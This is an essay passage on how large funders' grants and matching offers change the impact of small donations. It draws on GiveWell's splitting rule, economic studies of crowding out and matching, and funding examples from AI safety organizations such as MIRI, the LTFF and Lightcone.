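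Karnofsky called this guess very tentative and recommended $50 million for the top charities anyway, partly to avoid a sudden cut. But if the guess was right, a small donor's gift did more good when it freed a dollar for Good Ventures, at least by Open Philanthropy's values. Karnofsky still favored splitting as the default for the hardest coordination problems.

### Gaps that carry over

When a commenter asked in 2015 whether gifts would add to what the charities received, Karnofsky answered that each dollar would have a full dollar's worth of impact "this year". Carl Shulman objected that the effect might not last. If a charity still needs next year what it failed to raise this year, Good Ventures will again split the leftover gap, which a small donor's gift will have made smaller.

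Suppose a charity has a $10 million gap, all of it carries over, and Good Ventures pays half of what is open each year:

| | No small gift | $1M small gift in year 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Good Ventures gives in year 1 | $5M | $5M |
| Small donor gives in year 1 | $0 | $1M |
| Gap carried into year 2 | $5M | $4M |
| Good Ventures gives in year 2 | $2.5M | $2M |
| Charity's total after two years | $7.5M | $8M |

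After two years, the $1 million gift has raised the charity's total by only $500,000. The difference falls to $250,000 after three years and $125,000 after four. Good Ventures has kept its promise every year, yet it has given less than it would have without the gift, by an amount equal to most of the gift. New needs that arise each year add the same amount to both columns, so they don't change the difference.

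In practice some needs disappear if nobody pays for them in time. Let x be the fraction of the unmet gap that expires each year. A dollar given now saves x dollars of need that would have expired. Of the 1 − x that would have carried over, Good Ventures would have paid half, and the other half faces the same risk again the following year. Adding up all the years gives:

lasting increase per dollar given = 2x / (1 + x)

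If 10% of unmet needs expire each year, a gift of $100 adds about $18 in the long run. At 25% it adds $40, and at 50% about $67. A donor who wants to avoid having other funders offset their gift under this rule should therefore look for needs that will have expired by next year.

The formula may overstate the problem. GiveWell had already considered in 2014 whether one year's gifts would reduce the next year's grants, and judged the link very rough because charities' circumstances change and GiveWell usually recommended round numbers. A commenter on Shulman's argument added that a young charity that receives more money in its first year may grow faster and need more in its second, so the extra gifts could lead Good Ventures to give more. Shulman agreed that this mattered. One fix he suggested was for Good Ventures to pay half of only each year's new needs, though it would then have less control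 over how much each charity received.

### Is half a fair share?

A more basic objection to splitting was that Good Ventures could easily have paid for everything. In part 3 of *GiveWell: a case study in effective altruism*, Ben Hoffman argued that holding back made sense only if other donors would leave as soon as Good Ventures promised to fill the gaps. Nobody had seriously tested whether they would. Hoffman compared the situation to a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where a good strategy is usually to cooperate first and then copy the other player. Good Ventures could fund the charities fully, say that it trusted others to use their own money well, and survey donors to see what they did.

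Alice and Bob are not quite in a prisoner's dilemma, where each player does best by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does. Alice would rather pay than see the charity go without the money. But if Bob has promised to fill any gap, it makes sense for her to give elsewhere, and she need not be acting in bad faith. Another participant in the debate similarly argued that donors who consider room for more funding will automatically give elsewhere once a charity's needs are covered.

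Hoffman also thought a 50% share was far too low for a foundation with about $10 billion behind it. Giving away 5% of that a year would be $500 million, and the roughly $50 million for top charities was a tenth of that amount. By the same standard, someone who earned $80,000 and gave away $8,000 would owe the top charities only $800, and Hoffman guessed that most of GiveWell's donors already gave more than that. Hoffman also compared the $500 million with the roughly $40 million that other donors gave through GiveWell in 2015, which made Good Ventures' share about 93%. That figure is too high, because it compares Good Ventures' budget for all causes with what other people gave to one set of charities. Hoffman called the estimate very rough and, allowing for growth in other people's giving, settled on "well in excess of 80%".

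Karnofsky replied that splitting was an attempt to reach the result a friendly discussion with individual donors would have produced, had one been possible, and was not adversarial. He expected individual giving to grow, but to grow less if Good Ventures paid for everything, so he thought a share based on what people gave in 2015 would have been unfair in the long run. Half was within the plausible range, and a round number made it clear that the share had not been calculated from forecasts of individual giving. There had also been little time to decide, and he worried that donors who left would be hard to win back.

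Neither side had much evidence about what donors would do. GiveWell consulted S. Nageeb Ali, an economist at Pennsylvania State University who works on game theory, and published its notes as *A conversation with Professor S. Nageeb Ali, May 9, 2016*. Ali thought donors might take a couple of years to realize that their gifts no longer mattered, since people in laboratory experiments adjust slowly when incentives change. If that is right, a survey taken a year after Good Ventures began filling every gap could have found donors still giving without showing much about whether they would continue.

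Ali had not come across splitting before but considered it defensible. It lets the large donor move first and give everyone else a clear target without negotiating with each of them. Ali also knew of no theoretical work on the kind of coordination problem GiveWell faced.

The conversation also covered a compromise in which Good Ventures would pay half of the gap at first, then half of whatever remained after individuals gave. If individuals gave $2 million toward a $10 million gap, Good Ventures would pay $5 million at first and $1.5 million later. An extra dollar from an individual would then add 50 cents to the charity's total. The arithmetic is the same as in Shulman's carry-over, but both payments happen in one season and donors know about the arrangement in advance.

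The effect of funding a fixed share also depends on who else is giving. According to an essay from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, another large donor might fill any gap Good Ventures left, in which case a small gift would still change little. If all the large donors held back instead, the charities could end up underfunded.

### Sharing gaps in AI safety

The 2015 splitting rule never applied to AI safety. An Open Philanthropy grantmaker explained that it covered only GiveWell's top charities. Elsewhere, Open Philanthropy generally filled the gaps it considered important, though it often avoided providing too much of one organization's budget. A funder that limits a grant for this reason may still think the organization could use more money well, as the grantmaker Melanie Basnak has said of their own team's deliberate caps.

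The case for splitting is also weaker in AI safety than it was in global health. Donors other than Good Ventures gave roughly $40 million through GiveWell in 2015, so driving them away would have lost charities a lot of money. The LTFF granted less than that in its entire existence. If Coefficient left half of every AI safety gap for small donors, most of that half would probably go unfilled. Splitting makes more sense among the large funders. There are only about a dozen, so they can talk to each other and agree on shares, as Karnofsky said was often possible with another major donor.

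Small donors in AI safety also lack the early announcement that GiveWell's approach depended on. Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals* for AI governance work closed on January 25, 2026, after most people had finished their year-end giving, so a donor in December 2025 could not have known which applicants would get money. According to Coefficient Giving's *Our Process for Publishing Grants*, a grant usually appears in its database within a few months, sometimes only after the grantee has announced it. A few never appear, for reasons such as safety or privacy. Small donors therefore often have to give before large funders without meaning to, and a grantmaker who later asks for a budget can see what they gave. This is the same order of giving as under the filling rule, even if nobody has decided to follow that rule.

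Donors may still disagree about how to respond after a large funder announces its plans early. In July 2026, Coefficient Giving raised its announced funding for GiveWell's recommendations from $175 million to $1 billion, and told other donors that there was still a strong case for giving now instead of waiting a year. One participant in an online discussion suggested that other donors could fund smaller organizations that year and return to GiveWell later. A GiveWell employee replied that GiveWell had roughly doubled its plans when it expected more money, so Coefficient had not filled a fixed gap.

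AI safety organizations' needs can be just as hard to define. In the forum thread *What would your organisation do with extra funding*, Ryan Kidd of MATS wrote that it was well funded by Coefficient but wanted to expand its summer and winter programs and add another in fall 2026. Half of a gap like that is not a definite amount, because the plans depend on the money. Some of these needs expire, though. If MATS cannot afford a fall program, the people who would have joined it lose that chance, and a larger grant the next year cannot recover those months. A gift to MATS's reserves is much easier for a funder to offset later.

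Small donors can also get some protection by timing their gifts. A reader of GiveWell's 2014 post asked whether people who wanted to avoid funging should give in the spring. In AI safety, the equivalent is to give soon after an organization's main funder has settled its multi-year grant, if the organization still has a specific need. This only works if the organization can wait and is willing to tell donors about a grant that may not be public yet.

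More openness would help with this, though it has a drawback. In *GiveWell and the problem of partial funding*, Hoffman asked Open Philanthropy to list the investigations it had planned, started and abandoned. Karnofsky declined, partly because organizations might count on money that never came, and suggested that people ask about particular cases instead. Manifund is much more open. Everything on its platform is public, and it can pay out a grant within days. Before deciding, a small donor there can see who has already given to a project. Other donors can see this too, so two who like the same project may each wait for the other to pay.

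## Do large grants draw in other donors or drive them away?

When a large funder supports an organization, some donors decide that it no longer needs their money, which economists call crowding out. Others take the grant as a recommendation and give more, which economists call crowding in. Donors on Manifund may react in either way when they see who has already funded a project. (Funging is the reverse case, where the large funder reacts to the small donor.) Most of the research concerns government grants, and the estimates range from almost complete crowding out to substantial crowding in.

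### The neutrality result

The simplest theory predicts that private donors will cancel out a government grant completely. Suppose Carol and Dan each have $90,000 and support the same charity. Each chooses the gift that maximizes their own private spending multiplied by the charity's total income, and neither cares who provides that income. If Dan gives $30,000, Carol does best to give $30,000 as well, which leaves her with $60,000 and the charity with $60,000.

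Now the government taxes Carol $10,000 and gives the money to the charity. If she cuts her own gift to $20,000, she still has $60,000 to spend and the charity still gets $60,000. This was her best option before the tax, and it still is. Dan sees the same total and doesn't change his gift, so the grant has crowded out private giving dollar for dollar.

The economist Peter Warr published an early version of this result in 1982. In *On the private provision of public goods* (1986), Bergstrom, Blume and Varian proved more generally that a small redistribution of wealth among people who already contribute leaves the total unchanged. If the government moved $10,000 from Carol to Dan, Carol would give $10,000 less and Dan would give $10,000 more. The redistribution has to be small because a donor can't cut a contribution below zero. If Carol lost $40,000 to Dan, she would stop giving, he would give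 $65,000, and the total would rise by $5,000.

A foundation's grant costs Carol and Dan nothing, so the result is slightly different. When a foundation gives the charity $10,000, they each cut their gift to about $26,700, and the charity ends up $3,300 better off. Private gifts fall by 67 cents per dollar of the grant, and would fall by 99 cents if there were a hundred donors like them.

These predictions depend on donors not caring who gives the money. Andreoni (1990), in *Impure altruism and donations to public goods*, assumed instead that people also enjoy giving for its own sake, which he called a "warm glow". Donors then don't see someone else's gift as a full substitute for their own, so other people's gifts only partly crowd out theirs. The table shows what happens if Carol and Dan count each dollar of their own gift twice.

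| | Carol and Dan give | Charity receives | Private gifts lost per grant dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No warm glow** | | | |
| No grant | $60,000 | $60,000 | – |
| $10,000 grant from a tax on Carol | $50,000 | $60,000 | $1.00 |
| $10,000 grant from a foundation | $53,300 | $63,300 | $0.67 |
| **Warm glow** | | | |
| No grant | $72,000 | $72,000 | – |
| $10,000 grant from a tax on Carol | $64,000 | $74,000 | $0.80 |
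| $10,000 grant from a foundation | $68,000 | $78,000 | $0.40 |

Warm glow can reduce crowding out, but it can't produce crowding in. A grant draws in other donations only if it changes something else, such as what donors believe about the charity.

### Lead gifts as signals

List and Lucking-Reiley (2002), in *The Effects of Seed Money and Refunds on Charitable Giving*, tested whether an announced lead gift attracts others. They wrote to 3,000 households in central Florida on behalf of a new environmental policy center at a university. Each of six groups of 500 households was to help pay for a different $3,000 computer. The letters said that the center had already obtained 10%, 33% or 67% of the cost, and half the groups were promised their money back if the group missed its goal. Combining the refund and no-refund groups gives these results:

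| Share already raised | Households that gave | Average gift | Total from 1,000 households |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.7% | $15.42 | $581 |
| 33% | 6.4% | $26.12 | $1,668 |
| 67% | 8.2% | $39.87 | $3,260 |

Each extra dollar of seed money brought in about 79 cents from the households. They gave more even though the letters asked for less, and both groups for which seed money covered 67% of the goal gave well over the $1,000 still needed.

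Seed money worked about as well in the groups with a refund as in the others. This suggests that it does more than reassure people who doubt the campaign will reach its goal, since a refund gives them the same protection. List and Lucking-Reiley therefore found it more promising to think of seed money as a signal of quality. They also expected giving to start falling as the share already raised approached 100%, though they didn't test this.

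A much larger case comes from the American philanthropist MacKenzie Scott, who gave hundreds of nonprofits money they had mostly not asked for and could spend as they liked. Walsh (2025), in *How do nonprofits use cash windfalls?*, studied 567 of these gifts from 2020 to 2022. They averaged $8.4 million, and the average recipient got almost as much as its 2019 revenue. Walsh matched each recipient with four nonprofits of similar size and compared how their finances changed. Within two years of the gift, recipients had taken in extra contributions worth 64% of the average gift. Increased fundraising explained only a small part of this, since it was only weakly correlated with the extra contributions (0.16). Walsh concluded that the gifts had worked mainly as a good sign to other donors.

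The effect varied by type of organization. Nonprofits that provide services directly gained 91% of the average gift over the period. Those that made substantial grants of their own gained 41%, and by the second year extra government grants had replaced the extra private donations. Walsh suggested that the benefit faded as attention declined.

These percentages may overstate the effect of Scott's gifts. Her team looked for organizations with strong finances and leadership, which might have pulled ahead of the matched nonprofits anyway. Some donors may also have moved their money from the matched nonprofits to Scott's recipients. That would make the measured gap larger than the recipients' actual gain, and the sector would have gained nothing from the move.

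Attention from a foundation seems to help charities raise money even without a grant. Hungerman, Harrison and Li (2026), in *How do Foundations Help Charities (Beyond Giving them Money)?*, studied a $100 million competition whose sponsor offered publicity, introductions and advice to some of the losers. They estimate that this support brought the charities over $40 million in later income and substantially improved fundraising at the smaller ones. Since the charities were offered these kinds of help together, it is hard to say how much of the gain came from the foundation's endorsement.

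### Charities that stop asking

A grant can also reduce donations indirectly, if the charity responds by fundraising less. Andreoni and Payne (2011), in *Is crowding out due entirely to fundraising?*, separated this effect from donors' own reactions using the tax returns of 8,062 US charities, mostly in social services and housing, from 1985 to 2002. Because an event such as a hurricane increases both grants and gifts, they used statistical methods that try to isolate changes in grants and fundraising unrelated to such events.

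For each $1,000 of government grants, they estimated that:

- donors gave $45 more in direct response to the grant;
- the charity spent $137 less on fundraising, which cost it $772 in donations;
- total donations therefore fell by $727.

The charity kept $410 of the $1,000, counting what it saved on fundraising. In this estimate, all of the crowding out came from the charity's reduced fundraising. With other mixes of charities, up to 30% of it came from donors' own decisions to give less.

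Many charities stop raising money once they reach the year's target, and managers may prefer to spend the time on the charity's work, which may explain why a charity would give up $772 to save $137. NBER's *Do Government Grants to Charities Crowd Private Donations Out or In?*, Andreoni's overview of this research, describes a similar result for more than 13,000 Canadian charities. Private giving to those charities fell by nearly the full amount of the grants, yet individuals who gave directly gave more. The drop in individual giving came entirely from fundraising events such as gala dinners.

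To counter this kind of crowding out, Andreoni and Payne suggest that governments could require charities to match part of a grant with new private donations. They estimate that a charity that kept up its fundraising would keep its existing donors and gain the extra $45. Such a rule would help little if donors were leaving on their own.

### Winners and losers of UK lottery grants

Grants often pay for something new, which may keep attracting money after the grant ends. *Do grants to charities crowd out other income?* (Andreoni, Payne and Smith, 2014) looked for this effect in 5,071 applications to a UK program funded by the National Lottery between 2002 and 2006. Most applicants wanted money for new activities, and the average award was about £151,000. Assessors scored every proposal, but committees made the final decisions and sometimes funded a proposal over one with a higher score. The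 study could therefore compare winners and losers whose proposals had looked about equally good.

Winning a grant raised a charity's income by just over 20% on average in the following years. That figure includes the grant itself, so it rules out complete crowding out but not partial crowding out. The next table gives the increase in total income for each £1 of grant. A figure of £1 means other income didn't change, and anything below £1 means crowding out.

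| | Income £10,000–£100,000 | Income £100,000–£1 million |
|---|---|---|
| **All applicants** | | |
| Over three years | £0.88 | £0.93 |
| Over five years | £1.01 | £1.64 |
| **Close decisions at the same meeting** | | |
| Over three years | £0.87 | £0.48 |
| Over five years | £0.97 | £1.11 |

For the smaller charities, a pound of grant added about a pound of income. The evidence of crowding in at medium-sized charities is weak, because the £1.64 estimate is only weakly significant and falls to £1.11 when the comparison is limited to close decisions. In that group, the three-year figure of £0.48 suggests crowding out, which had disappeared by the fifth year. "No crowding out" is a safer reading of the UK data than crowding in, which is how Andreoni's overview for NBER describes the result. Charities with incomes above £1 million a year, for which a typical grant was small, showed no detectable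 gains.

Andreoni and colleagues think the results were better than in the US partly because a charity may not seek other funding for a project if the lottery turns it down. Winners also seemed more likely to survive, but the evidence was only suggestive.

Growth can also increase an organization's need for money. Two years after Scott's gifts, the recipients in Walsh's sample were spending about 50 cents more a year for each dollar of the average gift, and receiving about 26 cents more in contributions. If both increases continued, the recipients would use up the gift by about the fifth year and then have to cut back. Donors considering such an organization in its fourth year would see a real need for money that the original gift had helped create.

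### Why laboratory and field results differ

The largest estimates of crowding out by donors themselves come from laboratory experiments. De Wit and Bekkers (2017), in *Government support and charitable donations*, combined earlier estimates and found that about two-thirds showed crowding out and one-third crowding in. An extra dollar of government support reduced donations by 64 cents on average in experiments, whereas donations rose by 6 cents in data from outside the laboratory.

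IZA World of Labor's *Does government spending crowd out voluntary labor and donations?* describes a typical experiment in which one student gets $15 and an anonymous partner gets $5, or else they get $18 and $2, and the first student decides how much to give the partner. If students care only about the final amounts, anyone who would give at least $3 under the $18 and $2 split should give exactly $3 less under the $15 and $5 split. The students know exactly what their partner already has, whereas donors outside the laboratory often don't know about a grant when they give. The students also have no reason to treat the partner's $5 as a sign of quality, and no fundraiser is involved.

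This difference in knowledge probably explains part of the gap, but the field data also have problems, since popular charities attract both grants and gifts. De Wit, Bekkers and Wiepking compared four theoretical accounts in *Crowding-out or crowding-in* and found that none sufficiently explained the scattered results. Donors' beliefs about a charity's finances do seem to matter. In research on a 1986 US tax reform, as summarized by IZA World of Labor, donors cut their giving more when they thought a charity had plenty of other money.

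### Informed donors in AI safety

AI safety donors are more like the laboratory students than the households in Florida. Many know which organizations Coefficient supports and roughly why, and some use that information to decide where to give. A donor who follows Todd's advice to look for opportunities that Good Ventures does not fund will respond to a new grant by giving elsewhere.

The field's other large funders are even better informed. The Canadian research found some evidence that other foundations gave less to a charity after it won a government grant. Andreoni and colleagues report one suggested explanation, that foundations already know enough about a charity to learn little from the grant. SFF and Longview probably also learn little when Coefficient renews a grant to a familiar organization.

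A large funder's first grant to an unfamiliar organization can make that organization more attractive to other donors, because the grant is evidence that it is worth funding. As a made-up example, suppose a donor thinks that 30% of new research groups are worth funding, and that Coefficient funds 80% of those it looks at and 20% of the others. When Coefficient funds a group, the donor should raise the chance that it is worth funding from 30% to 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.14), or about 63%. The grant may also reduce how much good the group's next dollar does, but if the reduction is less than about 52%, the group is a better bet for the donor than it was before.

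A donor who already knew what Coefficient thought learns nothing new from the grant, which only reduces the need for their money. So the same grant can reasonably attract a newcomer to the field and drive away someone who follows it closely. The newcomer also has to hear about the grant, which can take months.

A small donor can more easily find out how much a grantee's fundraising falls after a large grant. An organization with a grant covering the next three years has less reason to write to people who might give $1,000. But grantees still have money to raise if they want a wider base of donors or if Coefficient will cover only part of their budgets. This kind of crowding out doesn't affect a donor who finds the organization without being asked, but it does mean that a lack of appeals is weak evidence that the organization has no use for more money.

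Growth after a large grant will mostly create needs that small donors can't meet. If a group that spends $2 million a year gets enough to spend $10 million a year for two years, it will need to replace $8 million a year when the grant ends to stay the same size. Few donors except large funders can provide that much. Small donors can still pay for particular items that the grant doesn't cover.

No published figures seem to be available on how AI safety organizations' other income changed after an Open Philanthropy grant. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), one of the field's oldest research groups, illustrates why it would be hard to judge a grant's effect from a single case. In February 2019, it received a grant of $2,652,500 over two years, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019). MIRI's *Our 2019 Fundraiser Review* lists a lack of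 data for comparing MIRI with other options and a recent change in US tax law among the reasons for supporters' behavior that year. Either could have changed donations with or without the grant.

MIRI's next grant from Open Philanthropy, for $7,703,750, was its largest yet. MIRI announced it together with $300,000 from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative and $100,000 from the LTFF. The large grant may have encouraged the other two funders, or all three may have reached the same opinion separately. Part of the money was to come through a partnership with Ben Delo, a cryptocurrency entrepreneur. Open Philanthropy dropped the partnership and other funders supplied that part, so MIRI received the same amount. Here the total didn't depend on who paid, as in the neutrality result.

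A better test would follow the UK design and compare groups that Coefficient narrowly decided to fund with groups it narrowly turned down. Coefficient may have the records to do this, though there could be too few close decisions to show much.

Even good data on one organization's income would leave out what other donors did with their money instead. Let r be the change in other donors' giving for each dollar of a grant, positive for crowding in and negative for crowding out. Then:

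value per dollar granted = v(organization) + r × (v(organization) − v(other donors' alternative))

If an organization does 10 units of good with a dollar, and other donors' alternative does 6, a grant dollar that draws in $0.64 from those donors, as in Walsh's sample, is worth about 12.6 units. A grant dollar that drives away $0.73, close to the US estimate for government grants, is worth about 7.1. If the donors' alternative is to spend the money on themselves, the figures are 16.4 and 2.7. Donors who lose interest in one AI safety organization will often give to another, so crowding out probably does less harm in AI safety than in the social services that Andreoni and Payne studied.

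A small donor can also provide the lead gift if the project is small enough. The seed money announced in the Florida letters ranged from only $300 to $2,000 toward a $3,000 goal. On Manifund, someone who gives $10,000 to a $30,000 project publicly funds a third of it. That may encourage people who know little about the project, especially if the donor explains why they gave, but people who know it well are more likely to notice that it now needs $10,000 less.

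## Does a matched donation bring in money that would not otherwise be given?

Under a 1:1 match, a donor promises an organization a dollar for every dollar that other people give it, usually up to a cap. Someone who gives $1,000 is told that the organization will receive $2,000. Whether their gift brings in the second $1,000 depends on what the matcher would have done with that money if nobody had claimed it.

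### What happens to unclaimed money

If donors don't claim all the matching money, the matcher might give the rest to the same organization anyway, give it to another charity, or keep it. The table shows what a $1,000 gift changes in each case, assuming a dollar does 10 units of good at the organization and 6 at the other charity.

| What the matcher does with unclaimed money | Extra money for the organization | Extra money for all charities | Units of good from the gift |
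|---|---|---|---|
| Gives it to the same organization | $1,000 | $1,000 | 10,000 |
| Gives it to another charity | $2,000 | $1,000 | 14,000 |
| Keeps it | $2,000 | $2,000 | 20,000 |

If the matcher would give the organization the money anyway, the match only changes how the grant is presented. If the matcher would otherwise give the money to another charity, the donor's gift redirects it without increasing the total that charities receive. This is useful if the organization makes better use of the money, but if the two charities are equally good, a matched gift is worth the same as an unmatched one.

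A match doubles the value of a gift only if the matcher would otherwise have kept the money. Employer matches often meet this condition, since a company usually keeps whatever its employees don't claim. Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the online forum LessWrong, tells its donors that Google matches employees' gifts up to $10,000, and mentions a 3:1 program for early employees of the AI company Anthropic. A foundation that keeps unclaimed matching money may still give it away in a later year, so its match may not fully double the gift.

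Other donors may also claim the whole match. Suppose it covers $100,000 and other people are going to give $150,000. An extra $1,000 then brings in no match money, even if it arrives on the first day and the organization counts it as matched. Let m be the match rate and q the chance that a gift brings in match money the organization wouldn't otherwise get. Then:

value per dollar given = v(organization) + m × q × (v(organization) − v(unclaimed dollar))

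If a 1:1 match has a q of 50% and unclaimed matching money would do 6 units of good per dollar, the gift is worth 10 + 0.5 × (10 − 6) = 12 units per dollar. This is the funging formula with f = −mq.

### Do matches persuade people to give?

Karlan and List (2007), in *Does Price Matter in Charitable Giving?*, tested donation matching on 50,083 past donors to a liberal US nonprofit. One-third got an ordinary fundraising letter, and the rest got the same letter with an offer to match their donation at a randomly chosen rate.

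| | Share who gave | Donors gave, per letter | Match paid, per letter | Extra donations per match dollar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No match | 1.8% | $0.81 | – | – |
| 1:1 | 2.1% | $0.94 | $0.94 | $0.13 |
| 2:1 | 2.3% | $1.03 | $2.05 | $0.10 |
| 3:1 | 2.3% | $0.94 | $2.81 | $0.04 |

Across all three rates, donations per letter were 19% higher when the letter offered a match. The higher rates raised no more than 1:1, and the size of the cap made no meaningful difference. Nearly all of the increase came from states that voted for George W. Bush in 2004, where donations per letter rose by 55%, so the effect may be quite different for another audience.

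The last column, calculated from the other figures, shows that a match can bring in little new money even when it persuades people to give. At 1:1, the nonprofit received $1.06 more per letter than without a match, but 94 cents of that was the matcher's own money. If the matcher would have given that money anyway, the match brought in only 13 cents of new money for each dollar the matcher paid. Donors may also have taken some of those 13 cents from gifts to other charities or from their own later gifts. Karlan and List describe an experiment in which Zurich students offered a match gave less in the long run than those who weren't.

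The letters with a match also told people that another donor cared enough to put up money, which could have increased giving by itself. Huck and Rasul (2010), in *Matched Fundraising*, separated the two effects by sending 14,000 letters to people who had bought tickets from the Bavarian State Opera, asking for money for a music project for disadvantaged children. When the letters didn't mention a lead donor, the average gift was €74. When they announced that someone was giving €60,000, it rose to €132. When they said this donor would use the €60,000 to match gifts, the average was €101 at a 50% match and €92 at a 100% match.

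About 4.2% of people gave when there was a match, compared with 3.5% when the lead gift was simply announced. This difference could be due to chance, and it didn't make up for the smaller gifts. Per 1,000 letters, people gave about €4,600 after the lead gift announcement, €4,200 with the 50% match and €3,900 with the 100% match. The project received all of the lead donor's €60,000 in the end. Huck and Rasul concluded that a charity that is free to choose should simply announce the lead gift, but that a match is better than no lead gift.

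In other experiments, matching has raised more money. A 1:1 match in another large mailing also reduced the average gift, but it attracted enough extra donors to raise more per letter. Huck's *Why a Lead Gift Often Beats a Match* describes an experiment with 185,000 people in Kyrgyzstan where matching raised total giving by 37%, and attributes this to poor donors being more sensitive to price.

Who offers the match can matter too. In *How Can Bill and Melinda Gates Increase Other People's Donations*, Karlan and List (2020) compared a match from the Gates Foundation with one from an anonymous donor for the same international development charity. The foundation's match raised more, especially from people who had already given to other poverty charities the foundation supported. Karlan and List think people took the foundation's name as a sign of quality. In a 2014 version of the paper, they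 reported that the effect lasted after the matching period ended. A match from a funder that donors trust could therefore attract gifts even if the funder would have given the matching money anyway.

### Is it honest to advertise a match that changes nothing?

Karlan and List noted that people may see a match as a marketing trick because they expect the matcher to pay regardless. If the matcher would, the appeal may lead donors who believe it to make a worse choice. Suppose a matched organization does 6 units of good per dollar and an unmatched one does 10. A one-to-one match makes the first appear to do 12. If it would get the match money anyway, a donor who chooses it gives up 4 units of good per dollar.

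"Your gift will be doubled" implies that the donor's decision affects the second dollar. That is misleading if the matcher would give the money anyway, even though the matcher does pay a dollar for each dollar that comes in. The Munich results weaken the defense that the extra donations do enough good to justify some misunderstanding, because the opera raised at least as much by saying that a donor had already committed the money. A charity whose matcher will pay regardless can say the same without misleading anyone. If the match is real, the charity can say what will happen to unclaimed money and how much of the match is left.

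### Matches from the Survival and Flourishing Fund

Someone who works part-time for SFF said that any matching money MIRI left unclaimed in its 2025 fundraiser would have gone back to Jaan Tallinn. They also guessed that SFF would have given MIRI less, "but not a lot less", if MIRI hadn't asked for a match.

Donations could therefore bring in matching money even if the match added little to SFF's spending on MIRI. Suppose SFF would have given MIRI $1.4 million outright, but MIRI chose an offer to match up to $1.6 million instead. MIRI could gain at most $200,000 from SFF by choosing the match, but the whole $1.6 million would then depend on what other people gave.

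SFF's algorithm also favors applicants who ask for a match, raising their scores to reflect the outside money they would need to claim it. In the simplest case, where every dollar does the same amount of good and the applicant claims the full match, taking the whole grant as a 1:1 match doubles the score. A match of 25 cents per outside dollar multiplies it by five. However, SFF also matches gifts that donors had planned before the pledge, as long as the money arrives afterwards, and donors don't need to know about the match. Some of the outside money that raises an applicant's score would therefore have come anyway.

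MIRI (2025) set a target of $6 million, with SFF matching the first $1.6 million. One person extrapolated from the early gifts and expected about $368,000 by the end of the year. Donors had given $514,853 by Christmas Eve, and MIRI received almost $1.3 million more in the last week, including $582,427 on December 31. According to MIRI's *Announcing major new donations, and recapping the 2025 fundraiser* (2026), about 350 donors gave $1,802,437 in total and claimed the full match.

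MIRI received $202,437 more than it needed for the match, so if everyone else would have given the same amount, no gift smaller than that changed what SFF paid. Together, though, the donors brought in the full $1.6 million match. Someone deciding on Christmas Eve couldn't have known that MIRI would raise more than it needed. If they thought there was a 60% chance that it would fall short, a $1,000 gift would have brought in $600 of match money on average. Even that may be too high, because MIRI says many people gave in the last days to help it reach the full match, and they might have given $1,000 less if there had been $1,000 less to raise.

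In January 2026 an anonymous donor offered MIRI $2.9 million to complete its $6 million goal. This was close to the amount MIRI still needed by its own count at the time, so an extra $1,000 donated by someone else in December may only have saved this donor $1,000. Dustin Moskovitz gave another $10 million shortly afterwards.

SFF pays match money only if an organization has claimed at least $10,000 in a quarter. Modeling Cooperation, which builds models of AI competition, had a 1:1 match of up to $26,000 and told donors that it needed $10,000 in donations to receive any of it. A $1,000 gift that brings the total from $9,000 to $10,000 releases $10,000, while one that brings it from $3,000 to $4,000 releases nothing unless other donors bring the total to $10,000. If the total without the gift is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $26,000, the gift releases $1,000 on average, the same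 as under a 1:1 match with no minimum or cap.

A donor may also have to do some paperwork. AI Safety Camp, a research program for newcomers, asked people who gave through Manifund to send it a receipt and let SFF contact them. If a donor ignored this request, the camp could have lost the match.

Lightcone Infrastructure's match for its 2026 fundraiser was 12.5 cents per dollar, on up to $2.6 million of donations. Lightcone had applied for 25 cents, but Tallinn is withholding half of what SFF recommends for it to recover $1.29 million of what he contributed to its legal settlement with the estate of FTX, the bankrupt cryptocurrency exchange. A $1,000 gift brings Lightcone $125 in matching funds and presumably reduces what Tallinn has left to recover by another $125.

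Lightcone's match may still have been worth more to its donors than MIRI's much larger one. Lightcone Infrastructure's *Our 2026 Fundraiser* showed $1,457,155 raised on one donation platform, well below the $2.6 million cap. Unless gifts made in other ways filled the rest, every extra dollar brought in match money. But the effect was small. If a dollar to Lightcone is worth 10 units and a dollar of unclaimed match money would do 6 units elsewhere, the match raises the value of each donated dollar to 10.5 units, counting only the cash. Lightcone also expected to shut down if it raised less than $1.4 million, so the chance of keeping it open mattered much more than the match.

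### Open Philanthropy's 2023 match

Open Philanthropy's 2023 offer of $2 for every $1 given to the LTFF also applied to the EA Infrastructure Fund, with the same $3.5 million limit. The Infrastructure Fund supports projects that build the effective altruism community. By December 21, donors had claimed all of the LTFF's match but only $1.3 million of the Infrastructure Fund's. EA Funds announced this and suggested that donors without a strong preference between the two give to the Infrastructure Fund.

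From then on, a $1,000 gift to the LTFF brought it $1,000, while the same gift to the Infrastructure Fund brought it $3,000. The extra $2,000 came out of Open Philanthropy's other grants. If a dollar did 10 units of good at the LTFF and 6 in those other grants, the Infrastructure Fund was the better choice as long as a dollar there did more than about 7.3 units.

The match may also have persuaded people to give. calebp had expected the LTFF to receive about $120,000 a month from donors by default. In about four months, it raised the $1.75 million needed to claim the whole match, or nearly $440,000 a month. But the fund was also saying publicly that it was short of money, and December is usually a good month for fundraising.

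Claire Zabel, who explained the offer on Open Philanthropy's behalf, warned donors not to treat it as a strong endorsement of either fund. The offer was meant to give more weight to the judgment of people outside Open Philanthropy who had looked at the funds and liked them. A donor who gave only because of the match would have defeated that purpose.

### Matches that nobody announces

A gift can also bring in money without a formal match if an organization limits how much of its budget comes from one funder. Coefficient Giving wrote in October 2025 that many of its top grantees want Good Ventures or any other single source to provide only a minority of their funding. Suppose the largest funder may provide at most a share s of the total, and everyone else gives O dollars. The largest possible grant L then satisfies L = s × (L + O), so:

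L = O × s / (1 − s)

If a large funder will provide at most a share s of a group's funding, each outside dollar allows it to give up to s / (1 − s) dollars more. That is 50 cents if the limit is one-third, $1 if it is half, and $4 if it is 80%. Coefficient estimates that a dollar from another donor can bring in about a dollar from Good Ventures.

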